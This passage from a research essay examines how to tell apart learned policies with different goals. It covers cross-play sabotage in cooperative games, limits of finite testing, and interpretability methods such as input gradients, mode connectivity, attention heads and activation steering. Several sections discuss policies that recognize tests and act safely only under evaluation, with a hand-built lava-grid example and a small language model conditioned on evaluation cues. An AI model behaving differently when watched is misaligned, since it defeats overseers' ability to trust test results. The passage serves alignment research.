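After training, the algorithm discards the manipulators. It never rewards the agents for another player's failure, but Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the agents end up satisfying the best-response requirement. The method is also about three times slower than ordinary cross-play minimization.

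In a small Overcooked kitchen called "cramped room", the results were:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimization | 240 | 1.25 |
| Cross-play minimization with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Judging by the scores, the first two methods had found almost completely incompatible conventions, but videos showed agents blocking the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing any dishes. Once rational policy gradient removed the incentive to block, the agents worked together perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen contains very little genuine diversity.

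That conclusion is probably somewhat too strong. The algorithm also trains agents a little with one another so that they don't fail merely because a partner is unfamiliar. This makes them more adaptable, so two of them can score 240 together even if they would otherwise follow different conventions. In the same kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues used a related algorithm to find a partner for a fixed policy that scored 240 in self-play. The fixed policy relied on both players circulating clockwise. The new partner moved counterclockwise, also a reasonable convention, and together they scored only 4.6. So the kitchen has at least two conventions that clash when one player is inflexible, but the low scores of the first two methods were still due to sabotage.

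Rational policy gradient can also find diversity where it exists. In a game that rewards two agents for collecting coins of the same color, it produced one agent that started with red and one that started with green. When paired, they adjusted to the mismatch, so their cross-play score fell but stayed above zero, while CoMeDi's fell to zero. When Lauffer and colleagues added a square that cost both players points, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it against unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with rational policy gradient avoided it.

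### From conventions to goals

Two Overcooked teams can have different conventions for dividing the work but the same goal of delivering soup. Still, the measurements used to find different conventions have the same structure as a search for goals on held-out levels. Self-play corresponds to the training levels, where a policy has to do well, and cross-play corresponds to the held-out levels, where it gets a bonus for being different. In both cases, a policy could get a high bonus because it has a different aim or because it reacts to the test.

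In the 2-by-5 grid, suppose the held-out level has the coin at L1 and the descriptor records the square where the agent ends up. A policy could take a normal route whenever the coin is at L5 and go to some fixed square whenever it isn't. Such policies could fill all ten cells, one per square, with perfect training scores. One cell would match the coin-seeker and another the corner-seeker. The other eight would contain policies that had only learned to detect a misplaced coin. DivDis penalizes a head that gives every unlabeled photo the same answer, but a similar penalty here would not exclude a policy that varies its response from level to level.

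These eight policies do have new goals if a goal is whatever a policy competently brings about. By that definition, "reach the corner if the coin is there, and otherwise go to U3" is a goal, although a strange one. But the list should contain goals that the original training process could plausibly produce, and these policies exist because the search rewarded them.

The remedies from cooperative games are hard to apply to a search for policies with different goals. Mixed-play works because the task reward is still correct after a failed handshake. But giving the task reward on held-out levels would penalize the proxy-seekers that the search is supposed to keep. The best-response requirement works because the reward is fixed and only the partner varies. But a search for goals has to let the reward vary, and any deterministic policy is optimal for some contrived reward function, so the requirement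 would exclude the eight strange policies only if someone first decided which reward functions count as natural.

### What a finite test can identify

Policies may recognize a test even if no search has rewarded them for it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case. In the theorem, a policy π(a|h, z) chooses an action a based on the history h of the interaction and a signal z, which carries some information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be an explicit announcement or a subtle regularity in the format of the questions. The theorem has three assumptions:

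- The evaluator sees behavior in only a finite set of histories.
- The possible policies include some that respond to z.
- At least two possible policies act identically in the tested histories but differently in others.

No test on those histories can therefore distinguish the two policies. Passing such a test rules out only the policies that would have failed it.

The proof is essentially the one for training trajectories, with tested histories in place of training states. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption and would hold even if z did not exist. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the existence of such policies follows directly from finite testing, as in Moore's result about finite experiments on machines.

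A policy's ability to recognize tests limits what an evaluator can learn by running more of them. Suppose a policy cannot recognize tests, and an evaluator samples 1,000 situations at random from deployment. If the policy misbehaves in none of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. If the policy can recognize tests, the same result does not justify that conclusion, and neither would a million more tests of the same kind.

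Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge during evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One policy always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path if it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates rose to 0.024% and 48.381%.

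Santos-Grueiro wrote these policies by hand, so the example shows what is possible, not what training is likely to produce. The second policy reacts only to guardrails and needs no concept of a test. It fails in roughly 97% of episodes without guardrails, so an evaluator who thought to remove them would have exposed it within a handful of episodes. Santos-Grueiro also presents a small language model whose behavior depends on whether its instructions mention evaluation. This shows that conditional policies can exist in real networks, but not that ordinary training tends to create them.

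### Keeping probes out of training

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using their probes only to measure policies and never to train them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the two uses differ in kind. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a coin-seeker, and that every coin-seeker passes a probe, as do 10% of other policies. A developer who keeps training new policies until one passes gets a coin-seeker with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 94%, however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead trains policies to pass the probe, the other 40% may learn to pass it without changing their goal, and the probability would then fall toward 60%.

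The experiments on hundreds of maze agents used tests only for measurement. The agents gained nothing by preferring a white gem to a yellow line, so their choices are unlikely to be a learned reaction to the test. However, repeated training finds rare goals slowly, which is the main reason to reward diversity.

Researchers could compromise by rewarding disagreement on some levels and reserving others for testing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the related point that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment. In the grid, the search might reward disagreement when the agent starts at L3 and the coin is at L1 or L2. A policy that walks left whenever the coin isn't at L5 would look like a coin-seeker on these levels, but it would walk away from the coin on a reserved level with the coin at L4. The reserved levels lose their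 value if researchers keep revising the search until the results on those levels look right, because that is also a form of optimization.

Making probes hard to recognize also helps. In the game where players can't see each other's moves, Sarkar and colleagues didn't need mixed-play, because handshakes were impossible. Santos-Grueiro gives a general bound on how much a policy's average behavior can differ between testing and deployment. The total variation distance is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the policy's observations carry about which setting it is in. If I is zero, the policy behaves the same on average in both. But the bound rises quickly. At I = 0.005, less than 1% of the maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69, it already allows a distance of 0.1.

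A probe that separates a coin-seeker from a corner-seeker can never look exactly like a training level, because the coin has to be somewhere new. It can still look like an ordinary deployment situation if coins turn up in different places there. But the evaluator then has to include such situations only as often as they occur in deployment. If only one deployment situation in a thousand separates two goals, the evaluator needs about 3,000 probes for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

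## Comparing policies by their internal mechanisms

A coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that make the same moves throughout training still have different networks, because they respond differently to a picture of a misplaced coin. The earlier proof does not cover a network's weights or its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A researcher could try to separate the two policies by comparing these, without moving the coin. However, two coin-seekers that start from different random seeds also have different weights, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with goals.

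### Input gradients

Suppose a policy for the lower row of the 2-by-5 grid takes two numbers as input, the agent's column x and the coin's column c. It computes a score, then moves the agent right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. A coin-seeker could use the score c − x, and a corner-seeker could use 5 − x. The coin is always in column 5 during training, so the two scores match in every training state.

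The two policies' gradients differ. A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each input changes. With the inputs in the order (x, c), the coin-seeker's gradient is (−1, 1) and the corner-seeker's is (−1, 0). Anyone with access to the networks can calculate these gradients at a training state and see from the second entry that only the coin-seeker responds to the coin.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, use gradients to train collections of image classifiers that rely on different features. A shared network first turns each training image k into a list of features hₖ. Several small classifiers gᵢ then turn these features into class scores. Training minimizes

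Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ*(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ*(hₖ)

where L is the usual classification loss, g* is a classifier's highest class score and λ is a weight. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so the second term pushes them apart.

A first-order approximation shows why this affects predictions outside training. Near a training point h₀,

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇gᵢ(h₀)

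The first term is about the same for every classifier that fits the training labels. The second depends on the gradient, so the classifiers' predictions diverge as the input moves away from h₀. In the grid, moving the coin from column 5 to column 1 changes the inputs by (0, −4). For an agent in column 3, the coin-seeker's score falls from 2 to −2, so it turns left, while the corner-seeker's score stays at 2.

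The method needs only labeled training data, whereas DivDis, D-BAT and ACE also need unlabeled images from elsewhere. Teney and colleagues still need outside information to choose among the finished classifiers. They tested the method on four-part images like those in the DivDis experiment. The table again shows the best accuracy that any classifier in a collection reached on each part:

| Collection | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Object photo |
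|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 classifiers, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 classifiers with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 classifiers with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 classifiers with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Approximate ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues repeated the first experiment five times, and all 160 ordinary classifiers relied on the digit alone. Repeated training would therefore have revealed only one of the four hypotheses. Adding the gradient penalty revealed all four, although accuracy on the harder ones remained well below the ceiling for each.

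Benoit and colleagues nevertheless state that methods based on outputs, such as DivDis and D-BAT, beat input-gradient methods "by a large margin" when the spurious feature matches the label almost perfectly. They left gradient methods out of their own experiments for this reason, so the claim summarizes earlier results. It doesn't hold everywhere, since eight classifiers with the gradient penalty beat DivDis with four heads on two of the three harder parts of these images, and 32 beat it on all three. Having more classifiers is an advantage in this comparison, but DivDis also had one because it used unlabeled images.

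The gains were smaller on ordinary photos. In a task where the background usually indicates what a person is doing, the penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues did not test the method on agents. Applying it to policies would mean comparing the gradients of their action scores in training states. These gradients are easy to compute, but comparing them may not reveal the policies' goals.

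Gradient maps can mislead partly because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Moving a coin is a much larger change. Langosco and colleagues computed a gradient map for the CoinRun critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, and found that it highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. But a visible coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates, so the coin's highlighting was a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

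Gradients can also separate policies that have the same goal. A third policy for the grid could use the score 10 − c − x. It matches the other two in training, but its gradient, (−1, −1), differs from the corner-seeker's. Yet its score is positive whenever the coin is in columns 1 to 4, so it always ends up in the corner, as the corner-seeker does. Teney and colleagues similarly warn that a large collection could split one good solution among several classifiers.

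It is also debatable whether this measure is internal. A researcher who could feed a policy slightly altered inputs could estimate the gradient without seeing its weights. In effect, the method tests each policy in situations just outside training.

### Straight paths between networks

A more thoroughly internal comparison mixes the weights of two networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are their lists of weights, the mixture

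θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

moves in a straight line from the first network to the second as t goes from 0 to 1. A researcher runs each mixture on ordinary data and records its loss. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L rises above a straight line between its two end values:

barrier = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂)]

If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. Networks with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

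Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this to text classifiers. They compared copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. On a set of misleading sentence pairs, some copies relied on shared words and would conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the cat scared the dog. Other copies took sentence structure into account.

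Copies with different strategies had a barrier between them, but copies with the same strategy usually did not. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary sentences, so they needed the misleading ones only to interpret the result. They sorted the copies into groups by the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the path. Suppose the loss starts at 0.4, dips to 0.2, returns to 0.4 halfway, dips to 0.2 again and ends at 0.4. The barrier over the whole path is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because the loss rises by that much between the two dips. Groups based on this gap predicted performance on the misleading sentences much better than a standard measure of how sharply the loss rises around each network.

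This evidence is weaker for policies with identical training behavior, because the groups also differed significantly in their performance on ordinary sentences. Behavior alone might have revealed part of the difference. The plain distance between two copies' weights gave results similar to the convexity gap, so it is unclear how much examining the path between them adds.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) makes the link to mechanisms explicit. It defines two networks as using similar mechanisms if both can handle the same changes to the input without a rise in loss. For example, a classifier that recognizes birds by shape can handle random backgrounds, but one that relies on the background cannot. Checking whether two networks meet this definition therefore requires altered images, whereas measuring a barrier does not.

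Researchers trained one image classifier on photos with a small box whose position gave away the label, which it learned to rely on, and another on the same photos without boxes. A curved path of low loss joined the two networks, but no straight one did, even after the researchers matched up corresponding neurons. They proved that some low-loss path exists between any two sufficiently large networks, so only straight paths could indicate whether two networks use the same mechanisms. They conjectured that if no straight low-loss path exists, allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons, the networks must use different mechanisms. They showed this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and supported it with experiments on larger image classifiers.

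The conjecture does not imply the reverse, that networks with different mechanisms always have a barrier between them. The grid policies are a counterexample. Their score can be written as wc + b − x, with w = 1 and b = 0 for the coin-seeker, w = 0 and b = 5 for the corner-seeker, and w = 0.5 and b = 2.5 for the policy halfway between them. With the coin in column 5, every policy along the path has the score 5 − x, so the training loss never rises, even though the coin-seeker and the corner-seeker have different goals. With the coin in column 1, the halfway policy heads for column 3.

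Barriers can also appear between networks that do the same thing. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that two networks typically have a straight low-loss path between them only if they shared their early training or their neurons have been rearranged to align. Ten neurons in a layer can be ordered in 10! ways, about 3.6 million, without changing the function the network computes. Two coin-seekers trained from scratch would therefore often have a barrier between them until their neurons were aligned. The measure seems better suited to policies fine-tuned from one shared network, like the BERT copies.

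A search for networks with new mechanisms could reward barriers directly. Lubana and colleagues do this when fine-tuning a classifier that relies on the box. Their method adds one term that rewards a barrier between the old and new networks, and another that rewards similar internal features with and without the box. When 60% of the classifier's original training images contained boxes, ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes gave 23.6% accuracy on images with the box in a random place, while their method gave 73.4%. But the second term requires specifying which feature to ignore. No one could specify that feature in a search for unknown goals, and rewarding barriers alone would favor networks that differ in any way at all.

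Neither study of straight paths tested agents. For policies, the shortfall in training return could take the place of the loss.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, come closest to testing whether internals seen in training predict behavior outside it. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when reading left to right. The string "())(" passes only the first rule, but the training data contained only strings that pass both rules or neither.

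All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they split into groups on strings like "())(". Of the models, 24% followed the counting rule exactly, and 10% applied the nesting rule to at least 90% of the new strings. The random starting weights and the order of the training data had about equal influence on which rule a model followed, and changing either could shift a model's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

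Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much a transformer draws on each position in the text. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far from the rest, in at least 80% of the relevant strings like those used in training. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

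They also compared ways of ranking models they had held back. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone (depth, width, weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

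If a developer has already tested many models with the same settings, the settings alone are a better guide than the internals. But the settings cannot distinguish models that differ only in their seeds, as goal-level enumeration requires. In settings that produced varied behavior, Li and colleagues found that the heads still helped predict which rule a model followed.

A second experiment, on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, gave similar results. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one gave the same questions in training. Of the models with an attention head that picked out the main auxiliary, 76% mostly used the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that used this rule had such a head.

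A list based on these heads would still have been incomplete. Eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting or rejecting a string by its first symbol. They could not have relied on this rule in training, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survived from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The researchers found the rule by grouping the models' answers to new strings. Checking for heads would not have distinguished these eighteen models from the ones that follow the counting rule, because no one-layer model had a hierarchical head.

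The heads also did not always do what their name suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced the models' attention with equal attention to all earlier positions, some models got worse at the nesting rule, as expected. But models with the most common type of hierarchical head got better at it, so this type of head predicted that a model would follow the rule even though its attention made the model worse at following it. Replacing attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Disabling part of a network in training situations may therefore reveal little about what that part does in other situations.

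These models were classifiers and text generators, and the researchers knew the two candidate rules in advance, so they knew what kind of head to look for. In CoinRun, someone who had never thought of "go right" as a goal would not know which internal pattern to search for.

### Moving the target inside a maze agent

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from editing activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

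The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on distance. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two targets split at some square. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. A description of this agent's goals would have to include both targets and the conditions under which it pursues each.

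About halfway through the network, the agent's activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 channels had high values at the cheese's position. To check whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

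Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one number in one channel to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In mazes without cheese, they measured how readily the agent took the path to each target square as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

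This is strong evidence that the channels affect where the agent goes, but weaker evidence that a researcher could identify a goal from training situations alone, because Mini and colleagues found the channels by moving the cheese outside its training region. They might have found them using only training situations, since the cheese also moved within the 5-by-5 region during training. The CoinRun coin never moved during training, so a researcher using only those situations could not look for channels that respond to changes in its position.

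The study also shows that tracking an object is different from pursuing it. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese. Finding no representation of the coin in a policy would be more informative, because a policy can hardly seek a coin it does not represent. Trinh and Nguyen reported signs that CoinRun agents lack such a representation, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too narrow.

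### Decoding positions and plans

Researchers can also search for such information automatically with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some fact, such as an object's position, from another network's activations. Training the probe requires examples in which the fact is known.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model they instructed to walk to a goal square in a grid. They recovered a rough map showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with the map and plans. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained less information about the overall map and more about the next move.

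The instructions had told the model where to go, so a probe that finds the goal square shows that the model represents the task, but not that the square is all it pursues. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers discovered this attraction by changing the grid and watching the agent.

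An agent's plans seem more closely related to its goals than its positions are. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that probes could decode plans from an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent had no separate planning module, so the result is relevant to the open question of whether such agents plan implicitly. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the decoded plans also tended to form connected paths and develop step by step, but the probes were less accurate. The paper suggests that the agent in that game may plan using somewhat different concepts from those the probes were trained to detect.

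In training, however, plans have the same limitation as trajectories. A coin-seeker and a corner-seeker that both go down first would have the same plan, ending at L5, and a probe for the target's position would give L5 for both. They differ in what would make them change the plan, and no single plan contains that information.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic objection that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can realize the same goal. It draws this conclusion from an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Linear and nonlinear probes trained to identify a network's task from its weights both failed.

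A linear probe's failure on raw weights is a good reason to be cautious about comparing them directly, but the weights may still contain the information needed to tell the policies apart. Consider a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both leave the input unchanged, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both reverse its sign. No linear probe can separate the first two settings from the last two, but multiplying the two weights does, since the product is 1 for the first two and −1 for the last two.

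A very flexible probe, by contrast, could learn to find the coin in the raw picture, before the policy has processed it. Successful decoding therefore shows that the information is available to the network, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention like the one on the maze agent.

### When a feature counts as a goal

Even a feature that clearly affects behavior can have several descriptions that fit the training data equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. It could detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it could detect men. Both descriptions match its activity on every training sentence, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man who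 is not a doctor could show which is right. Similarly, a CoinRun unit that is active near the end of a level might respond to the coin, the wall or the distance traveled.

The CoinRun critic shows how inferring an agent's goal from its internals can go wrong. The critic's value estimates peaked near the end wall, but the agent went through the wall when it could. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. In ordinary levels, the coin, the wall and the end of the level were all in the same place, so both networks could depend on the wrong feature without affecting the agent's moves.

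These cases suggest that researchers should check an internal feature's effect in a new situation before calling it a goal. In the parentheses models, a quarter of the heads of the most common hierarchical type switched to favoring the opposite positions on new strings. Lee, Liu and colleagues also cite a feature linked to refusing requests, which had been identified in a language model from chat-style text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

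However, in a simple enough network, a researcher can work out a feature's effect without a test. For example, it follows from the coin-seeker's score, c − x, that it will go left whenever the coin is to its left. For larger networks, Li and colleagues defend predictions based on correlation alone, comparing them to genetic studies that link red hair to tolerance of painkillers without explaining the connection. If a pattern has predicted behavior in hundreds of similar networks, a developer can reasonably use it to predict behavior in the next one. This could be especially useful if policies recognize tests, because a new behavioral test may then be misleading.

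But both arguments rely on knowing what the feature does outside training. In the first, the researcher calculates it, and in the second, other people have already observed it in similar networks. Using the representational sense of "goal" does not remove this requirement, because saying that a policy selects its behavior by how well it serves some outcome means that the policy would behave differently if another behavior served that outcome better.

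It therefore seems reasonable to treat an internal feature as a hypothesis about a goal until a calculation, an intervention or a test has established its effect. Intervening on activations can establish the effect without a new level, but it may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. For example, the maze agent's edited channel marked cheese where there was none.

Internal features can still be very useful as hypotheses for someone designing levels. A developer thinking only about coins would only move the coin. A gradient map that highlights the end wall would give that developer a reason to build a level in which the agent can walk through the wall.
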